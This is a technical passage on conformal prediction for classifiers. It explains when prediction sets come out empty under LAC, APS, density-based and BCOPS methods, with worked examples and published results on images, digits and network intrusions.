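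Radial basis function networks behave differently far from the data, because each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all examples, the logits approach zero, so every class gets a probability near 1/K. In the two-class example, both labels would get a probability near 0.5 at x = 20. The prediction set would be empty at α = 5%, where the bar is 0.81, and would contain both labels at α = 1%, where the bar is 0.21.

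Training can produce a similar effect in ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident predictions on them and on the most confidently classified inputs they could find near each one. This reduced confidence on noise and unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. Once the extra class has nearly all the probability, every original label falls below the threshold and the LAC set is empty. Both approaches require changing the network before an empty set can signal distance from the data.

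### Adaptive prediction sets

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) criticises LAC for applying the same threshold to easy and hard inputs. It proposes adaptive prediction sets (APS), the method mentioned earlier that adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold q̂. APS is designed to keep coverage close to 1 − α on each kind of input. For the brain scan with probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, the running totals are 0.48, 0.94 and 1. With q̂ = 0.90, the set contains the first two labels.

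In this version the set is never empty, because it always includes the label that brings the total up to the threshold, even if that is the first label. The drawback is that very confident predictions get more coverage than the user asked for. For example, if the target is 90% and the first label has a probability of 0.99, a set with only that label has 99% coverage.

Romano and colleagues correct this by sometimes leaving out the last label at random. For each input they draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and the score of label y becomes

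s(x, y) = (total probability of the labels more likely than y) + u · p(y|x).

No label is more likely than the first, so its score is u · p_max, where p_max is the largest class probability. Every other label has a score of at least p_max. The set is therefore empty exactly when u · p_max exceeds q̂, which has probability

P(empty set) = max(0, 1 − q̂/p_max).

With q̂ = 0.90, the chance of an empty set is zero for any p_max up to 0.90, about 5% for 0.95 and about 9% for 0.99. In an example from Romano and colleagues, the first label has probability 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, so the set is empty one time in six.

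Under randomised APS, an empty set thus becomes more likely as the prediction becomes more confident, the reverse of LAC. In the two-class example at α = 5%, the ambiguous input x = 0 never gets an empty set. The typical input x = 2 and the extreme input x = 20 both get one about 5% of the time, and whether they do depends only on the random draw. If OOD inputs tend to have less confident predictions than familiar ones, which is the assumption behind the maximum-softmax detector, they will get fewer empty sets.

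In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) describe the limiting case of a perfect classifier. The ideal form of APS would then return the correct label with probability 1 − α and an empty set with probability α, so every empty set would be a random omission of the correct answer.

Their ImageNet results can be used to calculate how often this happened with a ResNet-152 at 90% coverage. APS sets contained the true label for 95% of the 15,668 test images that the network classified correctly. With a shared threshold, a set that omits the network's first choice must be empty, so about 5% of these images, or nearly 800, got an empty set. At the same overall coverage, LAC covered practically all of these images, so it gave almost none of them an empty set. It offset this with lower coverage on hard images, covering only 23%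 of those whose true label ranked fourth to sixth.

### Regularised sets and software settings

APS sets are large on ImageNet because small, unreliable probabilities determine the order of hundreds of unlikely labels. With a ResNeXt-101 network at 90% coverage, they contained about 20 labels on average. RAPS, a regularised version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, reduced this to 2 by adding a penalty to the score of every label beyond a chosen rank. The penalty grows with each further rank.

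The penalty normally doesn't apply to the first label, so the formula for empty sets stays the same but uses RAPS's own q̂. Penalties raise some calibration scores, so they can also raise q̂. If q̂ reaches 1, empty sets become impossible, because the first label's score is never above 1. In the ResNet-152 experiment, the heaviest penalty raised the coverage of correctly classified images from 95% to 98%, which means about 2% of these images still got empty sets.

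In *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024) go further and replace the probabilities of all but the first label with a constant. The first label's score is still u · p_max, so the same formula applies. They also study a version that uses only each label's rank. If the classifier's accuracy is above 1 − α, this version returns either one label or none, and the input doesn't affect which. With 95% accuracy and α = 10%, every input, familiar or not, has a 5.3% chance of an empty set.

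Whether a user sees any of these empty sets depends on how the software implements the method. Angelopoulos and colleagues randomise in their experiments, but a single flag in their code turns randomisation off, which makes coverage slightly too high. They consider randomisation to matter little in practice because it changes a set by at most one label. But that label matters for an OOD alarm, since it can be the only one in the set.

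Readers also can't tell from the name APS whether a method can produce empty sets. Hagos and colleagues define APS without the random term and present it as a fix for LAC's empty sets, while *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* includes the random term in its definition. A programmer can create a third variant by accident, by using the running total up to and including each label as its score and keeping only labels at or below q̂. The label that crosses the threshold is then excluded, so every input with p_max above q̂ gets an empty set, even without a random draw.

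### Filling in empty sets

Sadinle and colleagues base their case for removing empty sets on the images that received them. When they applied LAC to postal digits with 95% coverage for each class, some test images got empty sets. They then gradually lowered the class thresholds until no set was empty. Many of the images that now received several labels were ambiguous even to the human eye, and 3 and 5 were among the digits most often confused. This suggests that an empty set was often a poor description of an image that could reasonably be one of two digits.

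Sadinle and colleagues warn that a rule that only minimises set size could fill the empty sets with any label at all, because the coverage target is already met while those sets are empty. If all classes share a single threshold, lowering it to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, removes every empty set. With 1,000 classes, however, this would admit any label with a probability of at least 0.001, so they prefer a separate threshold for each class when there are many classes.

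The simplest way to fill an empty set is to use the label an ordinary classifier would predict. In the two-class example at α = 5%, these labels would be wrong 33% of the time, while single labels outside the empty zone are wrong only about 1% of the time. A user could not tell the two groups apart from their sets. Gradually lowering the thresholds would not help, because with two classes it leads to the same single labels.

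An empty LAC set is therefore worth recording even if the user also wants a label. In this example, it indicates that the predicted label is much less reliable than usual. A person should perhaps look at such an input, but as a difficult case between known classes.

Sadinle and colleagues suggest that if many inputs with empty or ambiguous sets form a well-defined cluster, the cluster might be a new class. This relies on the inputs being close to each other, which a single prediction set cannot show.

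### Scores that measure evidence

Another approach keeps the classifier but replaces the softmax function, which discards the overall level of the logits. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, in *An Uncertainty Quantification Method Based on Evidence theory and Conformal Prediction*, turn the logit of each class k into an amount of evidence, e_k, by raising e to the power of the logit, after limiting the logit to a fixed range. The probability of class k is then

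p̂_k = (e_k + 1) / (K + total evidence).

This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the class probabilities. With no evidence, every class has probability 1/K. The conformal score is again one minus the probability, so an empty set means that the largest probability is below the threshold. But weak evidence now lowers that probability.

The softmax function gives the same probabilities for the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 as for −8, −9 and −10. The probabilities calculated from evidence are 0.59, 0.26 and 0.14 for the first set and almost exactly one third each for the second, provided the permitted range includes these logits. With a threshold of 0.45, the first input gets one label and the second gets none. However, the method depends on unfamiliar inputs having low logits. If a network gives one class a high logit for an input far from its training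 data, that class still gets a probability near 1.

Hoblos and colleagues trained a small image network, LeNet, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and set α to 1%. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, as OOD inputs, and also added heavy noise to the digits.

| Test images | Empty sets | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.23% | 99.57% |
| Digits with heavy noise | 27.83% | 71.64% |
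| Clothing | 23.76% | 69.39% |

An empty set was about 100 times as common for clothing as for ordinary digits, so it was strong evidence that an input was out of distribution. But empty sets still missed three quarters of the clothing images, and 69% of the clothing images were labelled as one particular digit. The sets for noisy digits contained the right digit only 10.48% of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten digits would be right.

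The low detection rate may be due more to the cut-off than to the evidence. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, averaged 2.24 on the clothing images, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. The network apparently had little evidence for most of these images, yet most passed the cut-off. A higher α would raise the cut-off and detect more of them, but also cause more false alarms. The experiment also doesn't show how much the evidence contributed, because Hoblos and colleagues did not report empty sets for the same network with an ordinary softmax score. Their conformal comparison used logistic regression, a much simpler classifier.

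In their second experiment, the sets grew on OOD inputs instead of becoming empty. They trained a two-class model on Titanic passenger data, with α at 10%, and used forest-fire data as OOD inputs. The average set size rose from 1.5 labels on familiar passengers to 1.73 on the forest-fire data. The 1/K rule explains why. About half of the familiar passengers got both labels, which is possible with two classes only if the threshold is at or below 1/2. An input with no evidence for either class has a probability of exactly 1/2 for each, so it also gets both labels.

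## Sets built from resemblance to each class

A density-based set contains the labels whose own training examples are common enough near the input. Hechtlinger and colleagues proposed this method so that sets would be empty far from the training data, where probability-based sets often contain a single label with high predicted probability. The method works as intended in low dimensions. Neural networks represent an image with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with that many dimensions the result depends heavily on the density estimate and the network. Density-based sets are also worse than probability-based sets at telling the known classes apart.

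### One density per class

Hechtlinger and colleagues use only one term from Bayes' rule, p(x|y), the density of inputs like x within class y. Dividing by p(x) would hide how rare an input is, because p(x) is a weighted sum of the class densities and shrinks along with them. Without the division, the score for each class falls as the input moves away from the data, until every label is rejected and the prediction set is empty. They also leave out p(y), so rare classes aren't penalized. A scan typical of MS gets that label even if only one patient in 1,000 has MS.

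The algorithm treats each class separately:

1. Split the labelled examples of class y into two parts.
2. Fit a density estimate, p̂(x|y), to the first part.
3. Compute the estimate for every example in the second part. The threshold t_y is the α-quantile of these values, so a share α of them lies below it.
4. For a new input, compute the density estimate for every class and keep each label with p̂(x|y) ≥ t_y.

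This is split conformal prediction with class-conditional calibration, using the negative density as the score. With the usual rounding of the quantile, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most α.

Only the ordering of the density estimates within a class affects the sets. If an estimator makes every density a million times too small, the threshold is a million times too small as well, and the same labels pass. An estimate with badly wrong values can therefore still give useful sets if it gets the ordering right, a requirement Hechtlinger and colleagues call "ordering consistency". The distance to the nearest training examples of the class can also replace the density estimate, and it is faster to compute. However, the ordering has to be right for OOD inputs too, and calibration cannot check this because the calibration set contains no OOD inputs.

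Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, describe what the two kinds of set minimise. LAC, the probability-based method of Sadinle and colleagues, minimises the average number of labels over familiar inputs, so an extra label in a region with almost no such inputs barely changes the average. Density-based sets minimise the total number of labels over the whole input space, where an extra label counts equally everywhere. They therefore include a label only where its class is dense, which leaves most of the space with no label.

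### The two-class example again

In the earlier example, the inputs of two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred at −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Density falls with distance from the centre, so each density threshold sets a maximum distance. At α = 5% this maximum is 1.96, so the prediction set includes "right" for inputs between 0.04 and 3.96, and "left" for inputs between −3.96 and −0.04. At α = 1% the maximum is 2.58, and the two ranges overlap where |x| < 0.58.

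| Input x | LAC, α = 5% | Density, α = 5% | LAC, α = 1% | Density, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | empty | left, right | left, right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 20 | right | empty | right | empty |

The input x = 20 now gets an empty set at both levels. Its credibility has fallen from 1 under LAC, the maximum, to the minimum. The midpoint, x = 0, is two standard deviations from both centres, so each label has a p-value of about 4.6%. Its set is empty at α = 5% but contains both labels at any α below 4.6%. The sets therefore distinguish the ambiguous midpoint from the remote input at α = 1%, but not at α = 5%, where both are empty.

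This separation makes more sets ambiguous. A density threshold cuts off both tails of each class, whereas LAC cuts off only the tail that faces the other class. To keep the same coverage, density-based sets must extend further into the region between the classes. At α = 1%, about 7.2% of familiar inputs get both labels with density-based sets, compared with 3.7% with LAC.

Density-based sets detect some novel classes better than LAC and others worse. LAC at α = 5% gave empty sets to about 92% of inputs from a new class centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Density-based sets would detect about 16% of that class, because in the middle they are empty only where |x| < 0.04. They would detect practically all of a new class centred at 20, which LAC would miss completely.

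### Experiments on photographs and faces

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet using Xception, an image classification network. They removed its last layer and described each image by the 2,048 features that layer would have received. For each of the 1,000 classes, they fitted a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each of the class's training examples and adds up the bumps. They checked the estimates by labelling each validation image with the class of highest density. These labels were correct for 72.1% of images, compared with 79% for the complete network, so the estimates had kept much of the information about class.

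They then tried images that belonged to none of the classes, and compared the sets with the output of Inception-v4, an ordinary classifier.

| Input | Coverage (1 − α) | Empty sets | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99% | 100 of 100 | "kite" most probable, at 8% on average |
| Jackson Pollock paintings | 50% | 11 of 11 | one class above 50% for 7 of 11 |
| A photograph of a boxing match | 45% | 1 of 1 | "volleyball", at 38% |

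The noise result holds under a strict limit on false alarms, but noise is easy to detect. Inception-v4 gave no class a high probability on the noise images, so a threshold on its largest probability might well have flagged them too.

The Pollock result is weaker than it looks because, at about 50% coverage, roughly a quarter of ordinary ImageNet validation images also got empty sets. All eleven paintings got empty sets, which is a much higher rate, so the method did treat them as unusual. But a detector that flags a quarter of ordinary photographs would be little use, and Hechtlinger and colleagues give no result for the paintings at a lower α. The boxing photograph got an empty set only at α = 0.55 or above. At α = 0.7, nine of the first 20 validation images had empty sets, including a bakery and a grey whale, both ImageNet classes.

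Another experiment used 200 images altered to fool a classifier. One attack, L-BFGS-B, changed each image until the classifier returned a wrong label chosen in advance. At 75% coverage, most of the resulting prediction sets were empty, 8% contained the original label, and 13.5% contained the attacker's label. DeepFool, which makes the smallest change that causes any error, rarely produced empty sets. Its sets contained the original label for 77% of images and the wrong label for 68%. Both attacks targeted the classifier's output, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attack on the density estimates.

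In the last experiment, which involved covariate shift, Hechtlinger and colleagues trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with aligned faces. The network was 96.3% accurate on held-out CelebA images but only 57.7% accurate on IMDB-Wiki, where poses vary much more. On CelebA, the share of empty density-based sets was close to α at every level, so nearly all the allowed errors were empty sets rather than wrong labels. This is the highest false-alarm rate allowed under the guarantee for familiar inputs. On IMDB-Wiki, high coverage settings gave many sets with both labels, and low ones gave many empty sets. The method could avoid many wrong answers there, but often by not choosing between the two labels, and the coverage guarantee no longer applied.

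### Density depends on the features

A better density estimate would not remove every difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the exact density cannot settle which inputs are unusual, because it depends on the coordinates. Density is probability per unit of volume. Stretching a region lowers the density there and squeezing it raises the density, although the inputs are the same. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then

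p(z) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|,

where the denominator is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. By choosing f, one can make the densities follow almost any ranking of the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of an image made up almost entirely of black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels look like the outliers, but they can have the same density as the black ones if their colour values are packed into a much smaller range.

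A network's features are also a choice of coordinates, which training selects to separate the known classes. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that if OOD inputs are spread evenly over such a space, ranking inputs by low familiar density gives the highest possible AUROC. This is because the best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio of their OOD density to their familiar density, and an even spread makes the OOD density constant. Whether OOD inputs are spread evenly depends on the features, and a user who has seen no OOD inputs cannot check it.

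In high dimensions, the densest point of a class is also untypical. If a class has 2,048 independent, normally distributed features with equal spread, nearly all its examples lie about 45 standard deviations from the centre, because the squared deviations add up to about 2,048. The density is highest at the centre, but practically no examples are there. The prediction set for an input exactly at the centre would include the class's label, with the highest possible p-value.

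### Tests on newer networks

Recent tests of class-wise densities and distances mostly evaluate detectors rather than prediction sets, but the two are closely related. These detectors flag an input when even its best-fitting class fits too poorly. If all classes share one threshold, this is the same as flagging an input whose prediction set is empty.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet networks, including recent ones trained on very large image collections. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from each class centre relative to the spread within classes. This distance ranks inputs in the same order as a bell-shaped density with the same shape for every class. When the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the method detected 57.5% of OOD images on average. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 raised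 the average to 65.1%, with individual networks ranging from 47.5% to 82.3%.

Higher accuracy on the known classes did not guarantee better detection. On NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to contain no ImageNet classes, distances from a SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy detected 41.8% of the images without rescaling, while those from a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy detected 68.7%. Müller and Hein attribute such differences to the length of the feature vectors, which in some networks varies far more than a bell-shaped distribution would allow.

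Even noise can go undetected. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of simple artificial images and counted a failure whenever more than 10% of a set was accepted as familiar. With features from one version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the ordinary distance failed on 14 of the 17 sets, but after rescaling it failed on none. Images with little variation, such as a single colour, often produce short feature vectors, which got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. The perfect result on noise with Xception is therefore weak evidence about other networks.

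The kind of density estimate matters as much. Järve and colleagues fitted kernel density estimates to the features of ResNet-18, a small older network, on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Even with a tuned kernel width, AUROC was 0.51 for both similar and very different OOD images, close to chance. A simple bell-shaped density reached 0.71 on the similar images and 0.77 on the very different ones, and the distance to the nearest training images reached 0.82 and 0.93, so the features contained useful information that the kernel estimates lost. These estimates covered all classes together, whereas Hechtlinger and colleagues fitted a separate one for each of 1,000 classes. Separate densities may not have helped, though. When Järve and colleagues estimated density with a diffusion model, a more flexible kind of network, conditioning on the class made almost no difference on two smaller datasets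 and slightly lowered AUROC on the 200-class one.

Fitting a separate shape to each class is difficult because each class has few examples. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, used a vision transformer with 768 features. They found that the spread of the features differs between ImageNet classes by more than chance would explain, which supports fitting separate shapes. But fully describing one class's spread takes about 295,000 numbers, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. On OOD images similar to ImageNet, the model with a full description for each class had an AUROC of 0.71, even though it shared some information between classes. A simpler model that ignored correlations between features reached 0.81. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and more images in each,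 the full model did best.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the geometry of the features helps predict which detectors will work. Detectors based on class centres or decision boundaries did better when the features of each class formed a tight cluster aligned with the classifier's weights. Using only such measurements, they could shortlist detectors for a new network without any OOD data. This makes choosing a score less of a guess, but someone still has to choose one for each network.

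### Losing the contrast between classes

Each density comes from one class alone, so it contains no information about which features distinguish that class from the others. Guan and Tibshirani simulated two classes with ten features. The first feature is centred at 0 in class 1 and at 3 in class 2, and the other nine are standard normal in both. A classifier could separate the classes using the first feature alone, but many density-based sets contain both labels.

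Label 1 can pass for an input from class 2 because all ten features count equally towards the distance from the centre of class 1. With exact densities and α = 5%, label 1 passes if the squared distance is at most 18.3. If the input's first feature is 3, that feature contributes 9 and the other nine add another 9 on average, for a total of about 18, so label 1 passes about 59% of the time. On the first feature alone, the same input would fail, because it would be three standard deviations from the centre of class 1.

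The uninformative features hide outliers in the same way. Guan and Tibshirani added outliers that resembled class 1 except that their second feature was centred at 3. At α = 5%, density-based sets were empty for 46% of these outliers, compared with 20% for probability-based sets. But density-based sets contained only the correct label for just 57% of familiar inputs, compared with 94% for probability-based sets.

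The ImageNet experiment shows a similar loss of contrast. At about 50% coverage, a quarter of Hechtlinger and colleagues' sets were empty, yet the sets averaged 2.7 labels.

Density-based sets can also be worse than probability-based sets at detecting novel classes. When Guan and Tibshirani trained on handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten, density-based sets did worse on both the familiar digits and the new ones. They explain that the features that separated the known digits also helped to identify the new ones. Probability-based sets can thus detect a novel class better when it falls between the known classes, as in the one-dimensional example.

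Treating classes separately does have a practical advantage: users can add or remove a class without retraining the rest. Prediction is slow, however, because every new image requires a density estimate for each class. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest restoring some contrast by subtracting the other classes' densities, which gives the score

p(x|y) − λ × (sum of the densities of all other classes),

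where a larger λ gives more contrast and a higher score means a better fit. On the Iris flowers, at 95% coverage, this gave boundaries like those of an ordinary classifier while leaving remote areas empty.

Too much contrast can undo the benefit. In the two-class example with λ = 1, the score at x = 20 is almost zero for both labels. At α = 5%, both thresholds are positive, so the prediction set is empty. But about 2.3% of the inputs in each class lie on the other class's side of zero, where their score for the true label is negative. At α = 1%, the thresholds are therefore negative, and the set at x = 20 contains both labels.

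Later methods add contrast in other ways. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of an input's distances to the different classes. In *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, Wang and Qiao (2022) learn a region for each class that keeps sets small while allowing for a new class in the test data. Guan and Tibshirani's own method, BCOPS, compares each class with a batch of unlabelled test inputs. In the ten-feature simulation, it gave empty sets to 84% of the outliers.

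## Using unlabelled test data to make outliers easier to reject

Labelled data alone cannot show how an unfamiliar input will differ from the known classes. But a hospital, for example, often has a batch of new scans waiting to be classified, and if some of them are out of distribution, the batch contains examples of what to reject. Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), uses such a batch without needing labels.

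### A model of the batch

Guan and Tibshirani treat the batch as a mixture of the K known classes and one extra class of outliers:

f_test(x) = π̃₁f₁(x) + … + π̃_K f_K(x) + ε·e(x).

Here f_k(x) is the density of x within class k, written p(x|y) earlier, and π̃_k is the share of the batch in class k. The outliers have density e(x) and make up a share ε of the batch. The class shares can differ between the training data and the batch, but the densities f_k must be the same in both. For example, MS may be common in training and rare in the batch. An outlier in this model therefore belongs to a novel class. A scan of an Alzheimer's patient from a new scanner doesn't fit the model, because the new scanner changes the density of a known class.

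Because the class shares can change, Guan and Tibshirani require coverage of 1 − α within each class. A guarantee that held only on average could fail if a poorly covered class became more common.

### Choosing where labels are expensive

Many sets satisfy this requirement, including the useless set of all labels. BCOPS looks for the smallest sets, with a weighting μ(x) that determines how much each label costs at x:

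minimise ∫ |C(x)| μ(x) dx, subject to P(k ∈ C(x) | class k) ≥ 1 − α for every class k.

C(x) is the prediction set and |C(x)| is the number of labels in it. The problem can be solved separately for each class. Including label k for inputs near x adds μ(x) to the objective being minimized and f_k(x) to the coverage of class k. The objective is therefore smallest when label k is included for the inputs with the highest ratio f_k(x)/μ(x), adding inputs in descending order until a share 1 − α of the class is covered. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

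The choice of μ connects BCOPS to the two older kinds of set:

| Weighting μ(x) | Ranking for class k | Resulting sets |
|---|---|---|
| constant | f_k(x) | density-based |
| density of the training data, f(x) | f_k(x)/f(x), proportional to p(k\|x) | probability-based |
| density of the batch, f_test(x) | f_k(x)/f_test(x) | BCOPS |

As already described, remote inputs can keep a label when μ = f, and a constant μ does not account for the contrast between classes. Setting μ = f_test penalises labels more heavily where the batch has many inputs. A region full of outliers has many batch inputs but few examples of any known class, so the prediction set there is empty.

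This choice also minimises the average number of wrong labels per test input. Every label given to an outlier is wrong, so minimising wrong labels favours empty sets for outliers, even though the test data doesn't mark which inputs are outliers.

The earlier example with two normal classes, centred at −2 and 2, shows what the batch adds. Suppose that 10% of the batch are outliers from a normal distribution centred at 20, with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest is split equally between the known classes. At x = 2, the ratio for the right class is about 2.2. At x = 20 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰, because the batch is dense there and the right class is not. If the batch had no outliers, the ratio at x = 20 would be 2, which is the highest possible value. With exact densities and α = 1%, the sets are:

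| Input x | LAC | Density-based | BCOPS, no outliers in batch | BCOPS, 10% outliers near 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left, right | left, right | left, right | left, right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 20 | right | empty | right | empty |
| −20 | left | empty | left | left |

BCOPS rejects the outliers near 20, and it gives both labels to inputs from the known classes only as often as LAC does, which is less often than density-based sets do. But BCOPS rejects only the kind of outlier that the batch contains. An input at −20 still gets a label, even though it is as remote as one at 20.

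Guan and Tibshirani point out that BCOPS can also return empty sets where several known classes are dense, because each class raises the penalty for including the others' labels. In this example, BCOPS at α = 5% returns empty sets for |x| < 0.36, as LAC does. They recommend a small α to keep BCOPS from excluding many such inputs.

### From densities to a classifier

BCOPS avoids estimating the densities themselves by training a classifier to tell class k from the batch:

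1. Split the labelled data and the unlabelled batch at random into two halves each.
2. For each class k, use the first halves to train a two-way classifier that separates labelled examples of class k from batch inputs. Its output estimates f_k(x)/(f_k(x) + f_test(x)), which ranks inputs in the same order as f_k(x)/f_test(x).
3. Apply this classifier to each input in the second half of the batch and to the labelled examples of class k in the second half. Keep label k unless the input ranks among the lowest α or so of those examples.
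4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every input in the batch gets a set.

The classifier cannot separate the two groups perfectly, because the batch also contains inputs from class k, but this does no harm. If class k makes up a third of the batch and no other inputs resemble it, the ideal output for a typical member of the class is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75, whether that member comes from the labelled data or the batch. For an outlier that resembles no known class, the ideal output is close to zero for every k.

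Step 3 is class-conditional calibration, so the usual limits on missed labels and false alarms hold within each known class for any classifier, as long as the class densities have not changed. The classifier's quality affects only how many outliers get empty sets and how many wrong labels remain. Guan and Tibshirani prove that if the densities are well behaved and the classifier's estimates become accurate as the data grow, the sets approach the ideal ones. With many features, accurate estimates usually require further assumptions, for example that only a few features matter.

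### Results with known outliers

The simulation with ten features, described earlier, favours this approach, because a classifier can learn which features matter. Guan and Tibshirani used 1,000 labelled examples and a batch of 1,500 inputs, a third of them outliers. For both BCOPS and the probability-based sets they used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. At α = 5% the results were:

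| Method | Outliers with empty sets | Known-class inputs with only the correct label | Coverage of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96%, 97% |
| Density-based | 46% | 57% | 96%, 97% |
| Probability-based | 20% | 94% | 94%, 95% |

BCOPS detected the most outliers and lost no accuracy on the known classes. On handwritten digits, with 6 to 9 as the new classes, BCOPS did better than probability-based sets on the new digits and slightly worse on the known ones, with either a random forest or logistic regression.

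The paper's most practical test of BCOPS used network connections from a 1999 contest on detecting intrusions. The labelled data contained normal connections and two types of attack, and about 3.5% of the test connections were attacks of types absent from the labelled data. An ordinary random forest labelled 99.999% of connections from the known classes correctly, but it labelled more than half of the unseen attacks as normal. BCOPS, with α at 0.05%, gave empty sets to 97.3% of the unseen attacks and only the correct label to 99.941% of the known connections.

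These percentages imply that an empty set reliably indicated an unseen attack. Out of 100,000 such connections, about 3,500 would be unseen attacks, and about 3,400 of those would get empty sets. At most about 60 of the other 96,500 would get one, so at least 98% of the empty sets would belong to unseen attacks. Few applications could use such a small α, because it works only if the classes are almost perfectly separable and every known class has thousands of labelled examples.

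### Estimating the detection rate without outlier labels

A user who doesn't know which inputs are outliers cannot count how many of them got empty sets. Guan and Tibshirani estimate this number by subtraction. Labelled examples show how often each known class gets an empty set, so if the user also knows how many batch inputs belong to each class, the expected false alarms can be subtracted from the total. The remaining empty sets belong to outliers:

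detection rate ≈ (empty sets in the batch − expected false alarms) / (batch size − inputs from known classes).

To estimate the class shares, they find a region for each class where that class is dense and assume no outliers fall there. By default, the region contains about 80% of the class. The share of the batch inside each region is then a weighted sum of the unknown class shares, which gives K equations for K unknowns.

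Suppose a batch has 1,000 scans and there are two known classes, healthy and Alzheimer's. The healthy region contains 80% of healthy scans and 5% of Alzheimer's scans. The Alzheimer's region contains 10% of healthy scans and 80% of Alzheimer's scans. If 42% of the batch lies in the first region and 37% in the second, the equations are

0.80 π̃_H + 0.05 π̃_A = 0.42

0.10 π̃_H + 0.80 π̃_A = 0.37.

The solution is 50% healthy and 40% Alzheimer's, which leaves 10% of the batch, or 100 scans, as outliers. If 111 scans get empty sets, and scans from known classes get them 4% of the time, then about 36 are false alarms and 75 are outliers. The estimated detection rate is therefore 75 out of 100, or 75%.

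The estimate depends on the assumption that no outliers fall in the dense regions. Suppose that 20 of the 100 outliers resemble healthy scans closely enough to fall in the healthy region. That region now contains 44% of the batch, and the same equations give about 78 outliers instead of 100. With 111 empty sets, of which 75 still belong to outliers, the estimated detection rate becomes 95%, although the true rate is still 75%. The error makes detection look better than it is because outliers that look like a known class are the most likely to get a label, and the method counts many of them as members of that class. Guan and Tibshirani's theorem gives the size of the error in the class shares. This error grows with the share of outliers and with their chance of falling in the dense regions.

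The estimate is also unstable when outliers are rare. If outliers make up only 1% of the batch, overestimating the known classes' share by half a percentage point halves the denominator.

On the digits, the estimated detection rates matched the true ones reasonably well with both classifiers. The same calculation estimates the false labelling rate, the share of inputs with at least one label that are really outliers. In the first version of the example, 889 scans have labels and 25 of them are outliers, so this rate is 2.8%. A user can choose α to keep this rate below a limit such as 10%, or to reach a target detection rate. For the network data, Guan and Tibshirani chose α to give an estimated detection rate of 95%, and they achieved 97.3%.

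### Using all the data for both steps

Splitting the data leaves only half for training and half for calibration, which is a problem when either sample is small. *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (Han, Xu and Guan, 2024) avoids the split with a method called CSForest, which trains each tree on random resamples of the labelled data and the batch. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples by chance. To compare a batch input with a labelled example, CSForest uses only the trees trained without either, about one in seven. Every example can therefore be used for both training and calibration.

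The method also uses a more general weighting, μ(x) = f_test(x) + w·f(x), where f is the density of the training data. Setting w = 0 gives the BCOPS weighting, and a large w gives results close to those of probability-based sets. Han and colleagues set w to 1 by default to balance accuracy on the known classes against detection of outliers.

Reusing the data lowers the guaranteed minimum coverage within each class from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, so at α = 5% the proven limit on false alarms is 10%. In the experiments with outliers, however, the true label was missing from about 5% of sets on most datasets.

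Han and colleagues measured the share of test inputs whose prediction set contained a wrong label, where any label is wrong for an outlier. All results are for α = 5%, and the batches included classes missing from training.

| Data | CSForest | BCOPS | Probability-based | Density-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 9.1% | 23.7% | 33.8% | 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 26.6% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 66.6% |
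| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Network intrusions | 0.01% | 0.06% | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 56.6% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 72.8% |

On the digits, CSForest gave empty sets to about 90% of the images from unseen classes. The labelled data had only 500 images per class, so avoiding the split made a large difference. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about the value of the batch, since probability-based sets were almost perfect too.

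The chest X-rays were much harder. The outliers were lung abnormalities caused by viruses, and even with CSForest, more than half of all test images got at least one wrong label. Using the test batch helped, but the viral abnormalities were still hard to separate from the known conditions. CSForest was barely better than BCOPS here, so splitting the data was probably not the main problem.

### Learning the boundary directly

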